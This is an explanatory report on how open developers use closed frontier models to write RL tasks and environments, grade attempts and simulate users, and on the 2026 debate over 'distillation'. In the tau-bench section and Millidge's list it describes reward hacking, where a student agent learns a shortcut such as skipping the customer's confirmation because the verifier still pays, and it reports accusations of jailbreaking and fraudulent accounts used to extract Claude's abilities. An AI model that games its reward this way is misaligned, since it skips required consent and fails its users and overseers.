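# Frontier models as task generators, graders and user simulators for training open agents

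## How agents are trained, and where a frontier model can enter

An AI agent is a language model that can act by using tools, such as a database query or a web search, provided by the software around it. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software runs the request and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is done or reaches a limit on the number of steps. Language models get most of their general knowledge from training on large amounts of text. Habits that make a good agent, such as looking things up before acting or recovering from an error message, come largely from a later phase called post-training, in which developers have the model imitate examples of agent tasks or practise the tasks itself.

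Many of the strongest agents run on closed frontier models. These are leading models whose developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private and offer access only through a paid interface, the API. Other companies, laboratories and academic groups train models and release the weights. These open developers can use a closed model in two ways. In trajectory cloning, they record the closed model solving tasks and train their own model, the student, to reproduce the recordings. In the hybrid route, the student solves the tasks itself, while the closed model writes the practice tasks, grades the attempts and plays the user. Researchers disagree about how much the hybrid route has contributed to open agents.

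### One order in a shop database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She wants whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts.

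The shop is the **environment**, the software the agent acts in. It has a state (the contents of the database), tools that read or change the state, and rules that determine what each action does. The agent also gets a written store policy. Under the policy text in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the agent must first identify the customer, by email or by name and zip code, and must describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it.

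The **task** is Mei Davis's request together with a way of checking the result. The **verifier** is the code or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and so sets the reward. In this shop, the verifier is code that gives a reward of 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome (a return of the water bottle, a refund to her credit card, no other change) and the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Otherwise, the reward is 0. In this report, a **grader** is a language model that does the checking, often against a written list of criteria (a rubric). Usage varies, and Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, use "grader" for both code and models.

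A **rollout** is one complete attempt, with all the agent's actions and all the replies it received. In a good one, the agent might ask for a name and zip code, find the account, read the order, work out the two savings, explain that only one change is possible, wait for a yes and call the return tool. In a bad one, the agent exchanges the chair straight away, and the shop's rules then block the return. A language model also plays Mei Davis. Yao and colleagues gave this **user simulator**, a version of GPT-4, a private instruction with her wishes and her mood. She is sad, in debt and not inclined to say much.

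Yao and colleagues point out that their verifier misses some violations of store policy. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without waiting for confirmation still scores 1. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that later audits found more faults in this version's tasks and rewards. Such a flaw inflates test scores, and it does more damage in training because the reward then pushes the student towards the shortcut.

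### Copying a recorded attempt

To clone, the open developer has the closed model serve Mei Davis, keeps the recording if the verifier passes it, and trains the student on the recording by supervised learning. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every point they assign a probability to each possible next token. Supervised training adjusts the weights so that the token in the recording becomes more probable. The quantity it drives down, the loss, is

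loss = −(1/T) Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, T is the length of the recording, p is the student's probability, and m_t is the **loss mask**, which is either 1 or 0.

The mask is needed because a recording contains more than the agent's own words. It also includes the store policy, Mei Davis's messages and the database's replies. The student has to read all of these to choose the right next action, but it shouldn't learn to write customers' complaints or make up database entries. The mask is therefore 1 on the agent's tokens and 0 on everything else. *Temp-R1* (2026) uses this approach to train an agent that answers questions about when things happened. It takes recordings written by GPT-4o, keeps those with well-formed steps and correct answers, and leaves the prompts, user inputs and retrieved material out of the loss.

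In cloning, then, the tokens under the 1s are the closed model's own.

### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning (RL) the student serves Mei Davis itself, several times over, and the rewards determine which of its attempts become more probable. A widely used method for agents is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It takes a group of rollouts of the same task and gives each one an advantage, a number for how far it did better or worse than the group:

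A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the student makes four attempts, and only the first ends with the right database and both figures. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The successful rollout lies 0.75 above the mean and the others 0.25 below it. The squares of those distances add up to 0.75. Dividing by four and taking the root gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about 1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens the student wrote in the first rollout and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the other three, with these numbers as weights. (GRPO also limits how far one update can move the student.)

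Published versions differ in how they average the squared distances. *Dr. MAS* (2026) divides their sum by the number of rollouts, as above. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by one less than that number, which changes only the scale of the advantages. In the example, they become 1.5 and −0.5.

The formula gives rare successes more weight. With one success in sixteen attempts, the successful rollout's advantage is about 3.87. The formula also applies the same advantage to every step of an attempt. If the agent identified Mei Davis correctly, read the right order and then refunded the wrong card, all of its steps get −0.58, including the correct ones. Over many groups, correct steps should still get a positive advantage on average, because they appear more often in rollouts that succeed.

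The loss mask works here as it does in cloning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the string 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with 0 for whatever the environment returned and 1 for whatever the student did next. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, likewise include the environment's tokens in the student's context but assign them no probability in the training objective. The difference from cloning is that the student now generates the tokens marked 1.

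### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and each advantage comes out as 0. The student has used the computation for four rollouts, but the reward doesn't change its weights. *F-GRPO* (2026) calls this "zero learning signal" and points out that four successes produce the same result. That is harmless after four successes, because the student can already do the task, but after four failures the data contains nothing that could teach it.

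This is the cold-start problem, and weak students face it often. A student that completes Mei Davis's order once in a hundred attempts will fail all four attempts in a group about 96% of the time. The chance that every attempt fails is still 85% with sixteen attempts and 53% with sixty-four. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model already solves about 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. Wang and colleagues trained three students of different sizes with sixteen rollouts per task, and each student never solved some 24–28% of the tasks during training. Some of those failures may be due to faulty tasks, since two frontier models that inspected a sample of the environments for bugs judged 12% to 14% of tasks impossible to complete.

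The usual remedy is a **cold start**, an initial round of supervised training that makes the student succeed often enough for RL to have something to reinforce. It can be small. The cold start for *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a model for operations research, used 1,410 verified demonstrations and 25 updates, with the stated aim of making useful attempts more likely during RL.

*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much RL benefits from demonstrations, which were a stronger model's successful trajectories. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs that an agent must fix, a student with 8 billion parameters improved from 11.2% to 15.9% with RL alone. Training on demonstrations first raised it to 21.5%, and the same RL method then raised it to 24.4%, so most of the gain came before RL. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the student had already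 had a short cold start to learn the tool formats, and the route with demonstrations used more computation. A second student, from a newer generation, started at 53.2% and reached 58.4% with RL alone and 59.9% with demonstrations first, a difference no larger than the spread between repeated runs.

That second student helps explain why some people think the problem is overrated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that the lack of a first non-zero signal rarely holds developers back, and that the variety of environments and the noise in verifiers matter more. He cites DeepSeek, which trained a reasoning model by RL straight from a pre-trained base, though less efficiently than with a cold start. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) similarly reports that a search agent reached about the same accuracy with or without a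 cold start, although without one, training sometimes collapsed partway and the agent produced garbled tool calls. The value of a cold start seems to depend mostly on how often the student already succeeds, and newer small models start from a much better position than their predecessors did.

Developers can also get around the problem without any copying. One way is to mix in easier tasks; one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described tasks with a 0% success rate becoming learnable after some steps of training on others. Su and colleagues had a second language model read the student's failed rollouts and write a short instruction, then let the student try again with that instruction. The mask excludes the instruction from the loss, so the student is never trained to reproduce it. Average scores were 7–58% higher than with plain GRPO, depending on the student and the test.

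Still, demonstrations are the obvious fix, and a closed frontier model is an obvious source. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks completions from a frontier model are probably most useful for a first supervised stage when a student model enters a new domain. A developer who then switches to RL has used both routes, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which one produced the result.

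### Where the frontier model's text ends up

In the shop, a frontier model could do any of four jobs. It could be the assistant, with its service recorded for the student to copy. It could create the shop and the task, as GPT-5 did for Wang and colleagues, writing the databases, tools and checking code for 1,000 environments. It could judge the finished attempt. GPT-5 did this too, using the results of the checking code, and a verdict of "completed" was worth 1 and "partially completed" 0.1. It could also play the user, Mei Davis.

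| Job | What the frontier model writes | Where that text goes | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator (cloning) | The assistant's messages and tool calls | The student's training targets | 1 |
| Task author (hybrid) | The order, the customer's wishes, the tools, the check | The student's context and the software behind it | 0 |
| User simulator (hybrid) | Mei Davis's messages | The student's context | 0 |
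| Grader (hybrid) | A verdict on the finished rollout | The reward R | Not in the sequence |

Training pushes the student towards the frontier model's wording only in the first row. In the other three, the frontier model still determines what the student practises and, as grader, whether training makes a given rollout more or less likely. If it passes an attempt that went ahead without the customer's agreement, the student learns to skip asking for it. But the student has to find every action itself, and the open developer has to pay for the computing behind the rollouts, most of which may fail.

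Developers use the same environments and tasks both for RL and to produce successful trajectories for supervised training, as Barber and Denain describe.

### Two meanings of "distillation"

Public argument over these practices mostly uses the word "distillation", which has a strict sense and a loose one.

The strict sense goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small one, and trained the small one on the large one's full list of probabilities as well as on the correct answers. Their example is a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and the ratio between the two holds information that the bare label "BMW" lacks. To make such small numbers count, they flattened the probabilities with a setting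 they called temperature, T:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the network's raw score for class i, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. On a standard test of handwritten digits the large network made 67 errors and the small one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. With the large network's probabilities as an extra target the small one made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they adjusted a single number, its built-in bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities attached to other digits.

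For a language model the counterpart is the teacher's probability for every possible next token, at every position. Developers do this with models whose internals they control. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers, which gave feedback on each token of the student's own rollouts, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). An outsider working through an API cannot, because closed developers don't hand out the necessary probabilities, as Lambert explains on his blog Interconnects in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

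In the loose sense, now in common use, distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on post-training shows how this connects to the strict sense. If the strict objective for whole answers uses the single answer the teacher wrote instead of the teacher's distribution over all possible answers, it becomes ordinary supervised training on that text. Trajectory cloning is therefore distillation in the loose sense and a rough approximation to it in the strict sense. The hybrid route doesn't approximate strict distillation, because there is no teacher's answer for the student to match.

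Whether the hybrid route is distillation in the loose sense depends on what training "on the outputs" means. The frontier model's task descriptions, customer messages and verdicts are all outputs, so the route is distillation if the phrase covers using them anywhere in training. It isn't if the phrase covers only outputs that the mask marks with 1s.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) takes the wide reading. It accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models, and the uses it lists include generating tasks for RL and grading against rubrics, which "made Claude function as a reward model". The *Issue Brief* (2026) published the same day by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, also lists grading among the methods of what it calls adversarial distillation. However, the abuse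 it describes is getting the grader to spell out its reasoning, which it contrasts with receiving only a score. A bare 1 or 0 for Mei Davis's order therefore seems to fall outside that description.

Lambert accepts the wide definition of distillation, and in his book he counts "verification for RL" as a common form of it. But in *The distillation panic*, on Interconnects, he argues that the offence in the Anthropic case was jailbreaking and using false identities, and that the phrase "distillation attack" will give a bad name to a technique the whole industry uses.

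The wide reading matches current usage, but it covers very different practices. A reader told that an open agent "was distilled" from a closed model learns little without knowing which text went into the loss. The same ambiguity affects output-based countermeasures, which alter, hide or mark the text a model returns so that training on it works badly or leaves a trace. They may not affect a student in the same way if it never trains to reproduce that text. Lawmakers may draw the line elsewhere. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, complains that a bill before the US Congress defines model extraction too broadly and relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Under such a definition, a developer's contract would matter more than how the text was used in training.

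## Three views of how much this route matters

The public argument about distillation is mostly about how Chinese open developers came so close to American closed ones, and it rarely separates the four jobs a frontier model can do. Some participants think much of the help from frontier models now comes through reinforcement learning. Others think nearly all of it comes from recorded answers in the early supervised stage, which would leave the hybrid route with little to add. A third view is that closed models are replaceable because open-weight models can now do the same jobs. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open models at the Allen Institute for AI, holds the last two views.

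### The case that it is a major channel

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that came near the best closed ones. Four days later the technology analyst Ben Thompson explained such successes in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. He thinks distillation gives Chinese laboratories a big advantage, though it doesn't account for everything they have achieved. He also thinks this advantage has grown over the past year as RL has become more important. Instead of building RL environments from scratch, he writes, Chinese laboratories can "simply use frontier labs models as teachers", and so improve quickly at much lower cost.

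Skipping the environments would save real work. The shop alone needs a database, tools, a store policy and checking code, and a developer needs many such environments. But Thompson doesn't specify what the teacher does, and his words fit trajectory cloning just as well as they fit the hybrid route. Lambert took him to mean that the frontier model scores the student's attempts, and much of the dispute that followed was about graders.

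Thompson quotes Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, who make a more careful claim about the size of the effect. They say distillation may account for a small share of a Chinese model's total ability but a meaningful share of its lead over American open models, whose developers have to respect the closed companies' terms of service. A strong base model gets most of its ability by other means, and distillation shortens the expensive final stage of development. If they are right, distillation could be important even if it contributes only a little to a model's total ability.

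The main evidence that anyone has used a closed model this way at scale is Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure. The company used account and network data to attribute more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the developer sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading against rubrics; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
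| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; agents that operate a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding; tool use and orchestration |

According to Anthropic, the two goals of such traffic are to collect responses for direct training and to generate "tens of thousands of unique tasks" for RL. The company attributes grading only to DeepSeek, doesn't name a laboratory that asked for tasks, and doesn't say how the 16 million exchanges divide between the two goals. Some of what it describes is clearly material for cloning. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, the working that a model produces before its answer. The disclosure therefore supports the claim that developers have used the hybrid route, but it doesn't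 show how much they have used it.

The numbers have since grown. In a letter of 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. All these counts come from the company making the accusation. SCSP's October 2026 report, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, treats them as lower bounds that nobody has independently verified.

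*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case from such figures that the effect is large. Part of its argument concerns graders. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes very little ability, but judging whether an agent has moved a whole codebase into another programming language, with every connected feature intact, takes a very capable model. A developer can't use RL to train on such tasks if its grader can't tell good attempts from bad ones, so a better grader would extend what the student can learn.

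CNAS infers that Chinese developers may depend on American models for expert-written data and RL environments, because China has few firms that sell them, as Scale AI and Mechanize do in the United States. It also takes the developers' behaviour as a sign that the traffic is helping them, since in a cutthroat market "it would be a remarkable strategic error" if it weren't.

That last inference makes some benefit likely, but a company that only wanted recordings to copy would behave the same way. The point about supply is more relevant to the hybrid route, since somebody or something has to produce the environments. CNAS concedes that outsiders can't measure the effect. They would have to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, in runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and they have access to neither the starting model nor the data. Comparing finished models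 doesn't help much either. Chinese models do relatively well on coding and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles. Their developers could have produced this pattern by distilling the skills that are easiest to extract, or by spending their money on the skills customers pay for.

The US government makes a stronger claim than the think tanks. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies list reinforcement learning among the things that Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba distilled, but don't explain whether that means tasks, grades or recordings. They also say DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is hard to reconcile with the models' release dates.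 OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason for the narrowed gap. In the same story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's commerce ministry denies that Chinese companies distilled American models but describes the practice as widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

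### The case that it adds little

Lambert had responded to Anthropic in February on his blog, Interconnects. He wrote that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were "only scratching the surface" as a training experiment, and were probably the work of a small team that most of the company didn't know about. He thought the exchanges were extremely unlikely to have been used in a live RL run, because the accounts were so scattered.

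He found the other two laboratories' traffic more significant. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated the combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. For comparison, the supervised dataset for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He thought distillation could still matter, but argued that RL makes it harder to benefit from a stronger model, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and a developer can't get them from another model.

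Lambert's reply to Thompson, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, is undated but probably from late July 2026. Simon Willison's link post of the same name as Thompson's article (2026) dates from 20 July, and Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, made the same case in a podcast recorded that week, *Open models recap*. Lambert objects that graders in RL are "messy" and wouldn't give a big lift, and that nobody can afford to use a model like Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as one. A large RL run involves millions of rollouts, and he recalled a figure of 20 to 40 million for the final run at Thinking Machines, an American developer. Sending each one to a closed model would be "insanely expensive" and slow, and the verdicts might be no better than those of a grader that a developer had tailored to its own tasks. Brand added that the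 grader has to be fast enough not to hold up training, and should ideally use the same processors as the student.

Suppose a rollout is 20,000 tokens long and the grader writes a 500-token verdict. Thompson gives the price of OpenAI's Sol as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, each verdict costs 11.5 cents, and 20 million verdicts cost $2.3 million. With rollouts of 100,000 tokens, the total is about $10 million. No university group could pay that, but a company that spends hundreds of millions on training could if it thought the verdicts were worth it. So for the largest developers, the objections about speed and tailored graders seem stronger than the one about price.

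Lambert's view of DeepSeek is well supported. If all 150,000 of its exchanges had been verdicts, they would have covered less than 1% of a run with 20 million rollouts. Anthropic attributes far more traffic to Alibaba, about 640,000 exchanges a day, so scattered accounts evidently don't prevent high volume. That would be enough to grade a run of the same size in roughly a month, but there is no reason to think this happened, since SCSP lists Alibaba's targets as agentic reasoning, software engineering and long tasks and doesn't mention grading.

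A small number of verdicts could also have a large effect. Lambert guesses that DeepSeek used its sample to initialise an internal model or to run a small experiment. If the internal model was a grader, Claude's judgements would keep influencing the rewards after DeepSeek stopped calling Claude, and the number of exchanges would be a poor measure of their effect.

Among the hybrid jobs, the objection from cost is also weaker for generating tasks than for grading or simulating users. A grader has to read every rollout, and a user simulator has to reply at every turn of every rollout, but a task is written once. The student can then attempt it many times, and the developer can reuse it for its next model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly, AsiaOne reported.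 The engineer was talking about answers that a developer keeps and trains on, but the same reasoning applies to tasks. If each environment took a hundred exchanges to generate, an invented figure, the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot would have been enough for 34,000 environments.

Lambert's account of what is scarce also supports this view. In the reply, he says prompts are often the hardest part of the work today, especially prompts with carefully designed environments for later RL. In the podcast, he says the frontier of data research is finding problems that are hard for current models, in environments where the student can't get the reward by cheating. He assumes that Chinese laboratories do this work much as everyone else does, but he doesn't consider how much of it they might hand to a closed model.

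Lambert's evidence for the supervised stage is better, but it can't settle the question about RL. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert explains by token-by-token training on Claude's text. That is good evidence of cloning, or at least of Claude's text somewhere in the training data. Looking for copied habits would miss the hybrid route, because the loss mask excludes everything the frontier model writes. Lambert and Brand also argue that if distillation explained these models' quality, anyone could match Kimi K3 or the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM models by training on their outputs, but that supervised training alone won't achieve this. Their argument counts against cloning as a full explanation, but it doesn't address frontier models' role in writing tasks.

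Lambert thinks, based on release dates, that Fable 5 came too late to have influenced Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI disagree, stating that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. The agencies don't publish the records behind that statement, and release dates alone don't settle the question, so an outsider can't tell who is right.

### Bottlenecks that a frontier model could work on

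Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, is more dismissive than Lambert. In June 2026 he granted that text from a frontier model gives a student model an efficient start. Zyphra uses such text too, he wrote, because it is much cheaper than paying human experts. He says American laboratories distil from people, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor that pay specialists to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese laboratories distil from the American models, but he says they could hire their own experts if they had to.

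He argues that the real leaps in ability come later, from RL with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on checking the result. Text from another model would be harmful at that stage because it is off-policy, meaning it doesn't reflect what the student itself would have done. Losing access to American models would therefore not particularly hurt Chinese RL.

Besides the variety of environments and the noise in verifiers, he lists reward hacking, in which the student earns the reward without doing the task, among the things that hold RL back. He also lists the bias that comes from generating rollouts with a slightly outdated copy of the student, which a developer does to speed up training. He calls these problems of "clever thinking and good engineering", and a developer has to solve them for itself.

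The hybrid route is largely an attempt to have a frontier model work on the environments and the verifiers. A frontier model can write environments, as GPT-5 did for Wang and colleagues. It can also write the code that checks results, grade attempts that code can't check, or look for loopholes in existing environments. Correcting for outdated rollouts is an engineering problem that task writers and graders don't help with, though a closed model may still help as a programmer. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to write, analyse and refine its internal software.

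Millidge argues well that cloned data isn't the limiting factor, but the factors he lists instead give some support to the people he is arguing against. His conclusion that RL would survive a cut-off needs the further premise that closed models aren't already doing these jobs, or don't do them much better than the alternatives.

There is a case for that premise, because a model could write many environments without relieving the shortage. A thousand shops, banks and booking systems from one model may be less varied than their number suggests. A grader also makes errors, and RL trains the student to exploit the ones that raise its reward. The impossible tasks found among GPT-5's environments are the kind of noise Millidge complains about. If such faults are common and hard to filter out, the environments will still need a lot of human engineering, and he will be mostly right.

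### The case that any strong model will do

Even if a frontier model does these jobs well, it doesn't have to be closed, as Lambert also argues in his reply to Thompson. He thinks the strength of the best open-weight models is "removing the need to use Claude/GPT APIs", and that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert and Brand mention that the leading open dataset of reasoning examples uses answers from QwQ-32B, which Lambert calls "ancient", and that many people have tried and failed to improve on it with stronger teachers. That finding concerns answers for the student to copy, and whether it extends to graders or task writers would need to be tested.

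Developers already use open models in this way. Lambert writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and the Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. According to Thompson, Thinking Machines relied on Chinese models to solve its cold-start problem. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that other American developers are building products on Chinese open models.

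Most of these examples involve supervised data or use of the model itself, but one from DeepSeek involves grading. A table that the vendor VESSL AI compiled from the laboratories' technical reports lists the reward source for DeepSeek V4 as the model in training, acting as its own grader. If the table is right, DeepSeek, which Anthropic accused of using Claude as a reward model, can now do at least some of that grading with its own model.

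How far this can go depends on how capable a model the jobs require. In his course, Lambert describes a capability threshold for model-written data, which became useful in post-training only with models of GPT-4's class. Earlier models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo weren't reliable enough. If that threshold stays where it is, the best open models passed it long ago, and a closed model is at most a convenience. If it rises with task difficulty, as the codebase example from CNAS suggests, the best available grader will always be worth having for the hardest tasks. CNAS expects a grader's value to differ between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and problems that take 10 million.

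MiniMax seems to have cared which model it used. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But Claude's lead over Kimi K3 may be small. SCSP reports scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The index measures how well models solve problems, which may differ from how well they write or grade them.

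If Kimi K3 learned from Claude, an American developer who uses it as an open substitute still depends on Claude indirectly. Thompson calls this "distilling the distillation" and therefore proposes a law that would let American developers learn from the closed models directly. Lambert mentions the same charge under the name "distillation washing", and thinks the strength of open models weakens it. A single developer may well be able to do without a closed model today, but the examples above don't show that open models as a group would keep improving at the same rate if all of them lost access to closed models.

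People might also replace closed models as a source of training data. Kevin Xu, an investor who toured the leading Chinese laboratories this year, argues on his blog Interconnected that distillation is a shortcut for companies short of data. He agrees with CNAS that China lacks an industry to sell them data, but unlike CNAS he thinks losing access to American models would be "a temporary setback", because an industry with such thin margins and low barriers to entry will appear if there is demand. It may already be forming. On a visit in April, Lambert and Brand were struck by how little outside data Chinese laboratories seemed to buy, but by July they were hearing of new Chinese companies selling it.

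Xu's view of who distils has held up less well. He expected distillation mainly from independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because technology giants have plenty of data from their other businesses. But the largest campaign Anthropic has alleged is by Alibaba, a technology giant.

### What would have to be true

Some of this disagreement would disappear if the participants said which job they meant for the frontier model. Thompson writes about teachers, and Lambert responds about graders. The strongest case for the hybrid route may be task writing, which neither examines at length. The rest of the disagreement depends on four factual questions.

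1. **What does each job yield?** The useful experiment changes one thing, such as who writes the tasks, and leaves the rest of the training alone. Thompson needs a large gain from at least one of the jobs. Lambert's arguments about cost and speed could all be correct and still leave a large gain from task writing.

2. **How does that compare with cloning?** A developer with a fixed budget for a closed model can spend it on recordings to copy, on tasks or on verdicts. Lambert and Millidge expect recordings to help mostly at the start. If they are right, the comparison should depend on how capable the student already is.

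3. **Does the model have to be closed?** This is a question about the finished student. It may come out just as good with an open model as its grader or task writer. If it comes out worse, it matters whether the difference grows as the tasks get harder.

4. **Do the defences reach it?** Closed developers hide their models' reasoning, and Lambert thinks recordings are very hard to train on without it. A verdict of 1 or 0 is useful without any reasoning attached, and so is a working shop database. If the defences spoil only the recordings, developers will have a reason to switch to the hybrid route even if it teaches the student somewhat less.

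## Frontier models as writers of tasks and environments

People have built few practice environments for agents. τ²-bench, the successor to the shop benchmark, has three. Wang and colleagues at Snowflake and the University of North Carolina used GPT-5 to build 1,000 with a pipeline called Agent World Model, which starts from little more than a list of website names. They published the prompts, so readers can follow the construction from start to finish.

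### From a website's name to working software

The researchers supplied the names of 100 popular sites, and GPT-5 extended the list and described what users can do on each service. Since the pipeline has to generate all the data itself, they prompted GPT-5 for services whose data is easy to fake, such as prices, bookings and order statuses, rather than news articles or search rankings. One filter keeps services where users mostly create, read, change and delete records. Another removes near-duplicates, and a cap keeps online shops from dominating the list.

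GPT-5 then writes ten tasks for each service before the software exists. Each task must be a single sentence with all the necessary details. One example is searching for a laptop and adding the cheapest one to the cart. A task must not depend on clicking through pages, and it assumes the user is already logged in. These tasks serve as the requirements for the software.

GPT-5 then designs a database with only the tables that the tasks need. For example, a task about cancelling an order leads to a table of orders with a status column. It then fills the tables with records that make the tasks possible. A task to update a product's stock needs a product in stock, and a search task should have both matching and non-matching records.

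The agent can access the database only through tools, which it calls using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The tools' code can run to more than 3,000 lines, which is too long for GPT-5 to write reliably in one go. GPT-5 therefore first writes a specification that lists each tool's name, inputs and outputs, and then writes the Python code that implements it.

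For each task, GPT-5 also writes criteria for success and failure, and a function that compares the database before and after a rollout and reports the relevant changes. During training, GPT-5 reads that report and the rollout and judges whether the rollout succeeded.

The pipeline tests the code by running it during generation. When something crashes, a model summarises the error and GPT-5 tries again, up to five times. The stages that produce databases, sample records and code averaged about 1.13 attempts. The pipeline tolerates a few broken tables or records, but the finished environment has to start and list its tools. These tests catch crashes but can miss a tool that runs without errors and does the wrong thing.

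The 1,000 environments have 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks in total. The average environment has 18 or 19 database tables, 129 records and almost 2,000 lines of code.

### The price of a thousand environments

Wang and colleagues report that 100 samples cost $57.09. The tool specifications cost the most ($23.74), followed by the sample records ($13.75) and the environment code ($12.81). Inventing the services and tasks costs only $0.99.

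The paper doesn't define "sample", and the total cost depends on what it means. Most stages run once per environment, but GPT-5 writes the checking code once per task, and each environment has ten tasks. If the $2.21 listed for checking code covers every task in 100 environments, 1,000 environments cost $571. If it covers only 100 tasks, they cost $770. Either way, an environment costs less than a dollar and a task less than eight cents.

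The researchers trained on 526 environments with 3,315 tasks, which would have cost $300 to $405 to write. A student that trains for the full 96 steps makes about 98,000 attempts at these tasks, so writing them comes to less than half a cent per attempt. Grading cost about $1.80 per step, or $170 for the whole run. At this scale, writing tasks costs more than grading, but each task is paid for only once, which becomes an advantage in larger runs.

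### What the students learned

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model that could already reason and use tools. They used only RL, so GPT-5's text was never a training target. They tested the trained models on BFCLv3, which measures whether a model calls the right functions with the right inputs; τ²-bench, whose tasks involve airline, shop and telecom customers; and MCP-Universe, which uses real services such as maps and financial data.

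| Student | BFCLv3 (%) | τ²-bench, one attempt (%) | MCP-Universe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 54.9 → 64.5 | 15.8 → 22.6 | 6.1 → 6.7 |
| 8 billion | 53.8 → 65.9 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 6.7 → 11.2 |
| 14 billion | 61.3 → 70.2 | 36.7 → 39.0 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

Every score rose, though some gains are small. The MCP-Universe percentages imply a test of 179 tasks, so the smallest student solved one more task than before, and the other two solved eight and seven more.

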